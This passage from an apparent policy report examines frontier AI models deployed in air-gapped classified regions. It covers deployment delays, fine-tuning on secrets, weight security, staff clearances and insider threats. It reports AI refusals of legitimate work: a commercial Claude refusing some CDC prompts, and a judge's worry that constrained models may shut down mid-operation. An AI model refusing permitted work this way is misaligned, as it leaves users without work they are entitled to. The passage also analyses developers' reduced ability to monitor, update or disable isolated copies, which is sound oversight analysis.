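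Public announcements can also come months after authorization. The Defense Department authorized Microsoft's OpenAI service for Secret information in early February 2025, but Microsoft didn't announce it until April 16, in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025).

Copying the weights into a region is probably quick, since they fit on a few drives, but testing and approval seem to take most of the time. Even a short delay can leave an agency with an older model, because developers release new models so often. OpenAI had released o1 by the time Microsoft announced the authorization that covered GPT-4o, and GPT-5 came out three weeks before Los Alamos announced it was running o3.

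Customers in classified regions may also have fewer models and features to choose from. AWS's Top Secret service started with one Claude model and an Amazon model that helps software search documents. Its tools for building agents were still to come. In GovCloud, which is not classified, AWS now offers models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

In 2026 the government got at least one model much sooner. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cyber abilities, on April 7. Within weeks, news reports indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court did not say whether the NSA ran it on a classified network, but if it did, the long delays of 2024 were not inevitable.

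On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its Secret and more restricted networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. The article doesn't give model versions or installation dates, so the agreements are better evidence of demand than of faster delivery.

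So far, operators of isolated regions have used frontier models mainly for inference. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the ways national security agencies use Claude. For all of these uses, the operator can load a finished set of weights and leave them unchanged.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

OpenAI has also put a model on a government supercomputer. Under a deal announced in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year and announced in August that o3 was running on the machine.

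Because o3 runs on Venado's own chips, OpenAI had to let the weights of one of its best models be copied from its ordinary data centers to a machine that the government controls. Scientists at Los Alamos share Venado with the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

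Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI work. That is about a third of one percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center in May 2026. If GPT-4 took 3,000 GPU-years to train, Venado would need about 14 months to train it again, or less because its chips are newer. Venado could perhaps train a model like the best of 2023 if the laboratory used it for nothing else, but it is far too small to train a 2026 frontier model.

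The same laboratories can now use a cloud for nuclear weapons secrets that their parent agency, NNSA, set up with AWS in June 2026. NNSA describes it as the first cloud with enterprise authorization for this category of data, called Secret/Restricted Data. It connects the agency's laboratories, factories and other sites so they can share engineering, simulation and data analysis tools. NNSA did not name an AI model or say how many chips the cloud uses.

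### Adapting a model behind the gap

An agency can make a general model more useful by giving it access to the agency's own files. The simplest way is to have software find relevant documents and add them to the user's question. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model's weights.

Microsoft has offered fine-tuning in its Top Secret cloud from the start. William Chappell, a chief technology officer at the company, told DefenseScoop in 2024 that officials would be able to fine-tune GPT-4 and add their own data. The January 2025 authorization also covered a service that lets customers train open models or build their own language models. This shows the tools were available, but not how many agencies had used them or on what scale.

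Palantir, a software company with many military customers, announced a similar offer in June 2026. The offer uses Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose weights are public. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies can train these models on their own data in air-gapped systems and keep the resulting weights. They can continue refining the models with feedback from daily use.

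With an open model, nobody needs to protect the original weights, and no developer can demand them back. The fine-tuned version still needs protection because it may contain secrets from the agency's data. However, the agency has to start from a model with published weights, and most of the best publicly available models are closed.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centers. The company would supply a copy of its model, and the Pentagon would supply the data and keep ownership of it. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a clearance. The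 Pentagon would first test the method on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

The Decoder writes that models had until then been able to read classified data but not learn from it. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's offer of fine-tuning in its Top Secret cloud. Agencies may not have used the offer, or the news may have been that the developers themselves would do the training. Either way, the plan starts from a copy of an existing model, so it would not show that anyone can pretrain a model behind an air gap.

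Training on secrets also creates a new problem inside the air-gapped region. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, pointed out that a single model serving the whole Defense Department might reveal information to staff without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Software can check a user's clearance before opening a document, but it can't reliably restrict access to information spread through a model's billions of weights. The safest solution would be a separate model for each group of people with the same access, which would require more training and more copies.

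The developer would probably not get the improved model back. A model that can repeat parts of Secret reports would presumably be classified itself, so the developer couldn't move it to an ordinary data center or sell it to the public. The developer might therefore learn a lot about running training jobs in an isolated region without gaining anything it could use in its next commercial model.

Amazon and Nvidia's plan for 100,000 GPUs at the Secret level and above could allow much larger training runs. But Martin's account of the May agreements covers only deploying AI, and the Palantir offer starts from models Nvidia has already trained. On this evidence, inference in isolated regions is established, fine-tuning is available but poorly documented, and frontier training has yet to be demonstrated.

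### What Anthropic can do once Claude is inside

A developer that runs a model on its ordinary service can watch for misuse, replace the model if it is faulty, and cut off a customer. It can lose all three powers when it supplies a copy of the model to an isolated region. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced the clearest public description of this loss.

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic supplies the models to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company then has no access to models in classified systems, can't see how anyone uses them, and has no technical means to disable or change them. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring software can't block anything.

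Anthropic can't send a small update for Claude, as it might for ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before approving it. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a better model, but the old one would keep running until someone inside the region removed it.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual, and the company had no way to enforce them with software. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such work and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

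The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. In a four-page memo explaining the reasons, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

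Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic replied in court that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing in public.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had issued it under two laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under one of those laws. She found it undisputed that the company had no hidden access to Claude after deployment. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public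 criticism.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, keeping Anthropic barred from military contracts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon's decision was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering asking the full court to review the ruling.

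Katsas's concern applies even without a remote switch, because training shapes a model's behavior and the model may later refuse a request even if its developer has no connection to it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court record contains no indication that the agency suspected malice.

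Testing would catch many such refusals, as Anthropic argued, but it can't cover every situation a military user might face. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation. An air gap can prevent a developer from interfering later, but the customer still has to trust how the developer trained the model.

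The Pentagon also had trouble giving up Claude. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. Engadget wrote that the United States reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran even after Trump's order. Anthropic could only object while the government decided when to stop using its copies.

### OpenAI's attempt to keep more control

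OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work just as Anthropic's talks failed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the deal as stronger than earlier ones because it relies on more than a usage policy. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says the agreement also upholds three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes decisions, such as social credit scores.

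OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones. It keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that check how people are using a model). OpenAI says it can run and update these classifiers itself to verify that the Pentagon respects the limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

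On paper, this gives OpenAI much more visibility than it had in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud in 2025, where Microsoft said that customers' prompts and answers were not available to OpenAI. In practice, visibility depends on what the government lets OpenAI's cleared staff examine. Those staff could not send suspicious prompts to colleagues at headquarters if the prompts contained secrets. Classifier updates would also have to pass through the region's transfer system and perhaps be approved again.

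OpenAI may also have gained the kind of power that Michael feared Anthropic had. If its classifiers can block requests as well as record them, a bad update could interrupt a military operation. Anthropic's arrangement ruled out that failure because the company could neither watch the model nor change it. A developer that wants to enforce its limits inside an isolated region must be able to intervene, and a military customer may see that ability as a danger.

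OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. That would end the government's permission to use the models, but it wouldn't erase the weights. Someone with access to the region would have to delete them, and OpenAI would need a cleared employee or a trustworthy record to confirm the deletion. The cloud provider could do this more easily than OpenAI, but the provider also depends on the government's goodwill for its classified business.

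*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, released after a lawsuit by The Intercept, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that it was a draft and that the final contract has no such clause. Even as a draft, it suggests that the Pentagon wanted to influence how OpenAI trained the model as well as the terms of its use.

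### More copies, and more places to protect

Each installation adds at least one copy of the weights. A model offered in all four of AWS's classified regions would need at least four copies there, in addition to those in the developer's own data centers and in ordinary cloud regions. A machine like Venado would need another. A thief has to reach only one copy, so even if a developer protected its own site extremely well, the model could still be stolen from a less careful host.

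Classified regions are probably among the safer hosts for frontier models, given their guards and cleared staff, but the number of model copies may grow faster elsewhere. On December 2, 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centers through AWS's AI factories. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the offer includes Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and that the more advanced Claude Fable is available in a limited number of regions. One early customer, the Turkish bank Akbank, uses Claude for customer support and to improve its risk management algorithms.

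The customer supplies the building, power and network connection, and AWS runs the system much like a private region. AWS says questions and calculations stay inside the customer's secure perimeter, and that neither AWS nor Anthropic can see the customer's data. This protects the bank's secrets well, but Anthropic also has to protect its weights in a building it doesn't control. For GovCloud, AWS says no operator can access a model's weights during inference. Similar protection at a customer's site would help against a curious technician, but it would also have to withstand people who have far more time near the servers. Google faces the same difficulty with Gemini.

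Anthropic may keep more control over these copies than over those in classified regions because AWS is the operator. If a site has an outside connection, AWS could deliver a new model or shut down an old one quickly. Anthropic could obey the June 2026 order on foreign access by switching off two models on its own service. It would need AWS to switch off a copy in a bank's data center in Turkey, and someone on site to switch off a copy behind an air gap.

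## Whether enough cleared people can be found

An isolated copy of a model needs people on site who can run it, repair it and switch it off. A frontier training site would need many more. A state that can't get in through a network has good reason to recruit someone who works there. More than a million people hold US Top Secret clearances, far more than such a site would employ. But few of them know how to train a frontier model, and many of the people who do aren't US citizens.

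### How many people a training site needs

No developer has published a staffing plan for an isolated training site. These estimates are for a site of about a gigawatt and combine published figures from ordinary sites and AI projects with some assumptions.

Builders are the largest group. In December 2024, Meta expected its Louisiana data center, now called Hyperion, to employ 5,000 construction workers at the peak and more than 500 people permanently. Crews change as the work moves from concrete to wiring, so perhaps 10,000 people in total would work on such a site. If a tenth of them worked on the secure interior, with its shielding, alarms and network cables, about 1,000 would need serious vetting.

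Data center technicians replace failed parts, handle drives and keep the cooling running. In 2024 Amazon promised at least 1,000 jobs at its Indiana site, so 500 to 1,000 people is a reasonable range for a site's staff, including guards and electricians. A rule that two people must always be present could raise that number, because staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, and staffing it with a pair takes about ten.

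Control plane engineers are the hardest to count. AWS recruits for a team that builds and deploys tools on air-gapped networks, but doesn't give its size. Google's handbook on running reliable services recommends at least eight engineers for a team that shares on-call duty at one site. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud opened with just over 60 services, which would need about 480 engineers if each had its own team of eight. A training site could manage with perhaps 20 services, which would need 160 engineers on the same basis.

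The best public evidence of how many researchers a frontier model needs is the list of people credited on it. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 names more than 500, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000. Some of these people only collected data or tested the finished model, so the larger figure is probably too high for one training site.

| Group | People to vet | Main assumption |
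|---|---|---|
| Builders | About 1,000 | A tenth of 10,000 workers build the secure interior |
| Data center technicians | 500–1,000 | Same staffing as an ordinary site |
| Control plane engineers | 160–480 | Eight engineers for each of 20 to 60 services |
| Researchers | 500–3,000 | Everyone credited on a model works inside |

Excluding builders, the site would need roughly 1,200 to 4,500 vetted people. Nevo argues that the strictest rules need affect only small groups, which suggests a much lower number, but the draft SL5 standard makes this hard to achieve. Thiergart and colleagues put every computer that can reach the SL5 Network in a "Red Zone", a hardened area that only people in the highest vetting tier may enter without an escort. A researcher who never worked with the weights would still need the highest tier, or a constant escort, to use one of those computers.

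### Why a lab can't simply request clearances

The US government has to approve the company as well as the person. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can't apply for its own approval. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks whether that need comes from work on a classified contract, according to its guide *Submitting a Sponsorship Request*.

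The company must also be organized under US law, have senior managers who qualify for clearances, and be free of foreign influence the government considers unacceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken money from foreign investors, so they may have to negotiate protections before the government approves them for a particular project.

Individuals can't start the process themselves either. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants, describe six steps:

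1. The employer makes a job offer, usually conditional on vetting, and an agency or cleared contractor sponsors the applicant.
2. The applicant completes a detailed questionnaire and, if required, gives fingerprints.
3. The agency checks credit, identity and law enforcement databases, and may grant an interim clearance.
4. An investigator verifies the answers and may interview the applicant and people who know them.
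5. A government adjudicator decides whether the applicant is eligible.
6. The government enrolls the person in continuous vetting, which regularly checks records for signs of trouble, such as an arrest or suspicious payments.

Even someone with a security clearance can see a particular secret only if their work requires it. A lab's commercial model normally isn't classified, so the government usually has no reason to clear the researchers who train it.

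A lab with a classified contract can get clearances for the employees who work on the contract, as OpenAI has for some of its engineers. It could also assign those employees to its commercial training site. But it couldn't use the contract to clear hundreds of other researchers who don't work on the government project.

An agency could solve this by making the training run itself a classified project. The lab would then need the government's permission to continue, because officials can end a company's approval when it no longer needs classified information, or revoke it if the company fails to meet the security rules. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a lab might reasonably hesitate to put its main research program in that position.

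### The supply of cleared people

The last official count by clearance level appears to be in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). It shows that 1,251,958 people, including 472,576 contractors, had Top Secret clearances and access to classified information on October 1, 2019. If a site needed 4,500 vetted people, that would be less than half a percent of the total.

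The wider pool has grown since. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, about 5.5 million people were eligible for access at some level through the Defense Department by early fiscal year 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million were using that eligibility. The other 3 million or so have already passed an investigation, and many could start a cleared job much sooner than a new applicant.

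The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that transferring a vetted worker within the department takes up to two days. The council also warns that the eligible population includes people who have left but remain in the system. Many others are soldiers with no data center experience. A lab could probably find its guards, electricians and some of its technicians in this pool, but it would be much harder to find engineers who can fix a training run across 100,000 chips.

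CoreWeave's partnership with Leidos suggests that even large AI companies want help finding cleared staff. Constantin wrote that the constraint on CoreWeave's classified business was "not chips but clearance", which in this case means approval of facilities as well as staff.

### How long a clearance takes

In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, ClearanceJobs reported. The Top Secret figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate, and 126 for an adjudicator to decide.

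Older figures look better partly because they often counted only the fastest 90 percent of cases, whereas the new average includes all of them. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it examined was inaccurate, and that a third was off by 20 percent or more. Much of what officials told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait. The new figures are therefore weak evidence that the process has slowed, but a better guide to how long a lab should expect to wait.

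The Performance Accountability Council reports that investigation times for the highest-risk jobs, measured the old way, fell from 157 days to 60. But DCSA's pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter, so the wait could grow again.

DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official describing AI that would make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human. This might shorten the records search, but the final decision is now the longest stage.

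Around 80 percent of government workers going through vetting can start work on a preliminary decision before the vetting is finished, though many of their jobs are less sensitive than handling frontier weights. A lab could let new employees work on less dangerous models while they wait, but it would be unwise to give them access to the most valuable weights before the investigation is complete.

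The average Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, or about eight months. That would not delay a site that takes two years to build, provided the lab found a sponsor early, but it would be a serious problem for a lab that waited for an emergency. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to, so a lab would have to vet its staff before it knew whether it needed them.

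### Researchers who aren't US citizens

Frontier labs don't appear to publish their employees' citizenship. The best-known substitute is a study of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 by MacroPolo, a think tank that was part of the Paulson Institute. Among the top fifth of AI researchers working at US institutions, 37 percent had taken their first degree in the United States, 38 percent in China and the rest elsewhere.

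These figures include universities and are based on where people studied, not their citizenship. Some researchers from abroad have become US citizens, and some foreign citizens earned their first degree in the United States. If half of the 63 percent who studied abroad had since become US citizens, and everyone else already was one, about 32 percent would not be citizens. A lab with 1,000 researchers would then have more than 300 who couldn't get an ordinary clearance.

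DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the main exception, called a Limited Access Authorization. It lets a non-citizen see specified information, classified no higher than Secret, for one program or project, and ends when that work does. The employer first needs an export license or official permission to disclose the information, and the senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the request. The applicant then undergoes the same level of investigation as for Top Secret.

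This could work for a few specialists on a Secret contract, but it would not let any of them into a Top Secret region. The procedure is designed for exceptions, so filing a separate case for each of 300 researchers would be an odd use of it. Citizens of NATO countries working on NATO contracts also have a narrow route, but training an American company's commercial model wouldn't qualify.

Becoming a citizen removes the formal barrier to a clearance. However, permanent residents usually have to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and many researchers are on temporary visas. A lab that needs these researchers cleared within two or three years can't rely on naturalization.

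The lab could instead divide the work, with citizens inside the classified region and everyone else testing ideas on smaller models outside. The people inside would then have to diagnose problems without help from some of the colleagues who understand the code best. That might be tolerable for a few weeks of fine-tuning, but it would be a much bigger problem during months of frontier training, when a fault can leave the whole cluster idle.

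### Staffing rules for three kinds of region

AWS's Top Secret cloud allows only cleared US citizens, the strictest rule of the three arrangements and the hardest for a frontier lab to copy.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud requires its staff to live in the EU and is moving toward requiring EU citizenship, as it already does for its security leader. These rules help keep the staff under European law, but citizenship is a poor test of whether someone might steal a model, because foreign intelligence services can recruit a country's own citizens.

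The draft SL5 standard replaces government clearances with five private tiers, called Sensitivity Levels. Thiergart and colleagues assign each position to a tier according to its access to protected models and critical systems.

| Tier | What the employee accepts | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Same kinds of agreement as SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
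| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel; approval by a second person for critical work | Interviews with the employee and references |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for handling weights; restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring; checks repeated every 13 months |

All five tiers use a private version of the SF-86, the government's questionnaire. The draft doesn't require US citizenship, which makes it far more practical for today's labs. A lab that wanted to add that requirement would need legal advice, because an American employer generally can't reject refugees or many permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law or government contract requires citizenship.

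A company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. It can interview references and search public records, but it can't freely consult intelligence files or classified databases. Some agencies also require a polygraph test, which federal law bars most private employers from using. The value of polygraphs is disputed, but intelligence about a foreign recruiter would clearly be useful.

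Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that the tiers are enough and list this among the draft's most important unresolved questions. A lab might need a classified contract, an arrangement for the government to share information, or a new law that lets officials help vet its staff. A new law would fit a commercial training site best, because the lab could get vetting help without making its model a government secret.

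### Microsoft's cleared escorts

A clearance indicates that the government found someone trustworthy, but it doesn't show that they can do the job. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. These systems held sensitive but unclassified information, including material that supported military operations, and were separate from the air-gapped Secret and Top Secret regions.

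The engineers in China couldn't log in to the government system themselves, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. An engineer would send an escort the commands for a change, such as a firewall update, and the escort would enter them. Many escorts had little coding experience, and some earned barely more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but couldn't really tell.

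A malicious engineer could have hidden a harmful command in a long script, and the escort would have run it with genuine credentials. The citizenship rule restricted who could type commands but didn't require that person to understand them. ProPublica didn't report that anyone had stolen data this way.

Within days, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a review, and in August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit. In September it banned cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and tightened the rules for supervising other foreign workers. Congress wrote a ban covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into the defense law passed that December.

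These changes closed the most obvious gap, but a lab could easily recreate the underlying problem. Under the SL5 draft, a visiting chip engineer without SenL-5 vetting would need a SenL-5 escort. An escort who didn't understand the chip could stop the visitor from pocketing a drive but probably not from installing altered firmware. The lab would need escorts with almost the same expertise as the visitors, and vetted people with that expertise are the hardest for it to find.

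### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira met every formal requirement for cleared work. He was an American citizen who worked as a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard and held a Top Secret clearance. In 2022 and 2023 he shared classified material about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with an online chat group, first by typing it out and later by photographing printed documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty the next year and received a 15-year sentence.

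Jack Teixeira's job was to help maintain the network, which gave him access to far more information than he needed to read. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence and taking notes, and that supervisors had warned him. Some of them didn't report what they knew to the proper security officials. Night-shift workers were also sometimes alone for hours and could print documents without anyone checking.

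Teixeira appears to have wanted to impress his friends, and no foreign state recruited him. Vetting can look for debts, crimes and suspicious contacts, but it is much worse at predicting this kind of behavior. The case also suggests that technicians deserve as much attention as researchers, because a junior employee who maintains storage systems may have wider access than the scientist who designed the model.

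### What two-person rules can stop

Supporters of private vetting can reply that a site shouldn't depend on finding only honest people. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present in Red Zones at all times, and two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve critical operations on protected models. Software could enforce the approval rule by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

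If one vetted person in 1,000 would help a foreign state, and each case is independent, a site with 1,000 people would have a 63 percent chance of employing at least one such person but a 26 percent chance of employing two or more. Those two would also have to find each other and work on the same operation. NIST's security catalog suggests rotating who is paired, which would make that harder.

The real advantage would probably be smaller, because a state that had recruited one insider could ask which colleagues were unhappy or in debt and use that to recruit a second. People who work together every night also come to trust one another. If one routinely approves whatever the other asks, the second signature is no longer a real check.

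Monitoring and physical limits help when that happens. A weight enclave's slow outbound line would give other staff time to notice someone copying a model. Someone carrying out a drive would have to get it past guards and a pair of interlocking doors. A night-shift technician with Teixeira's habits would have a much harder time taking a frontier model than Teixeira had taking printed documents.

These measures would do little to stop a researcher from memorizing the method behind a training run and later explaining it to someone outside, and the second person in the room would see nothing unusual.
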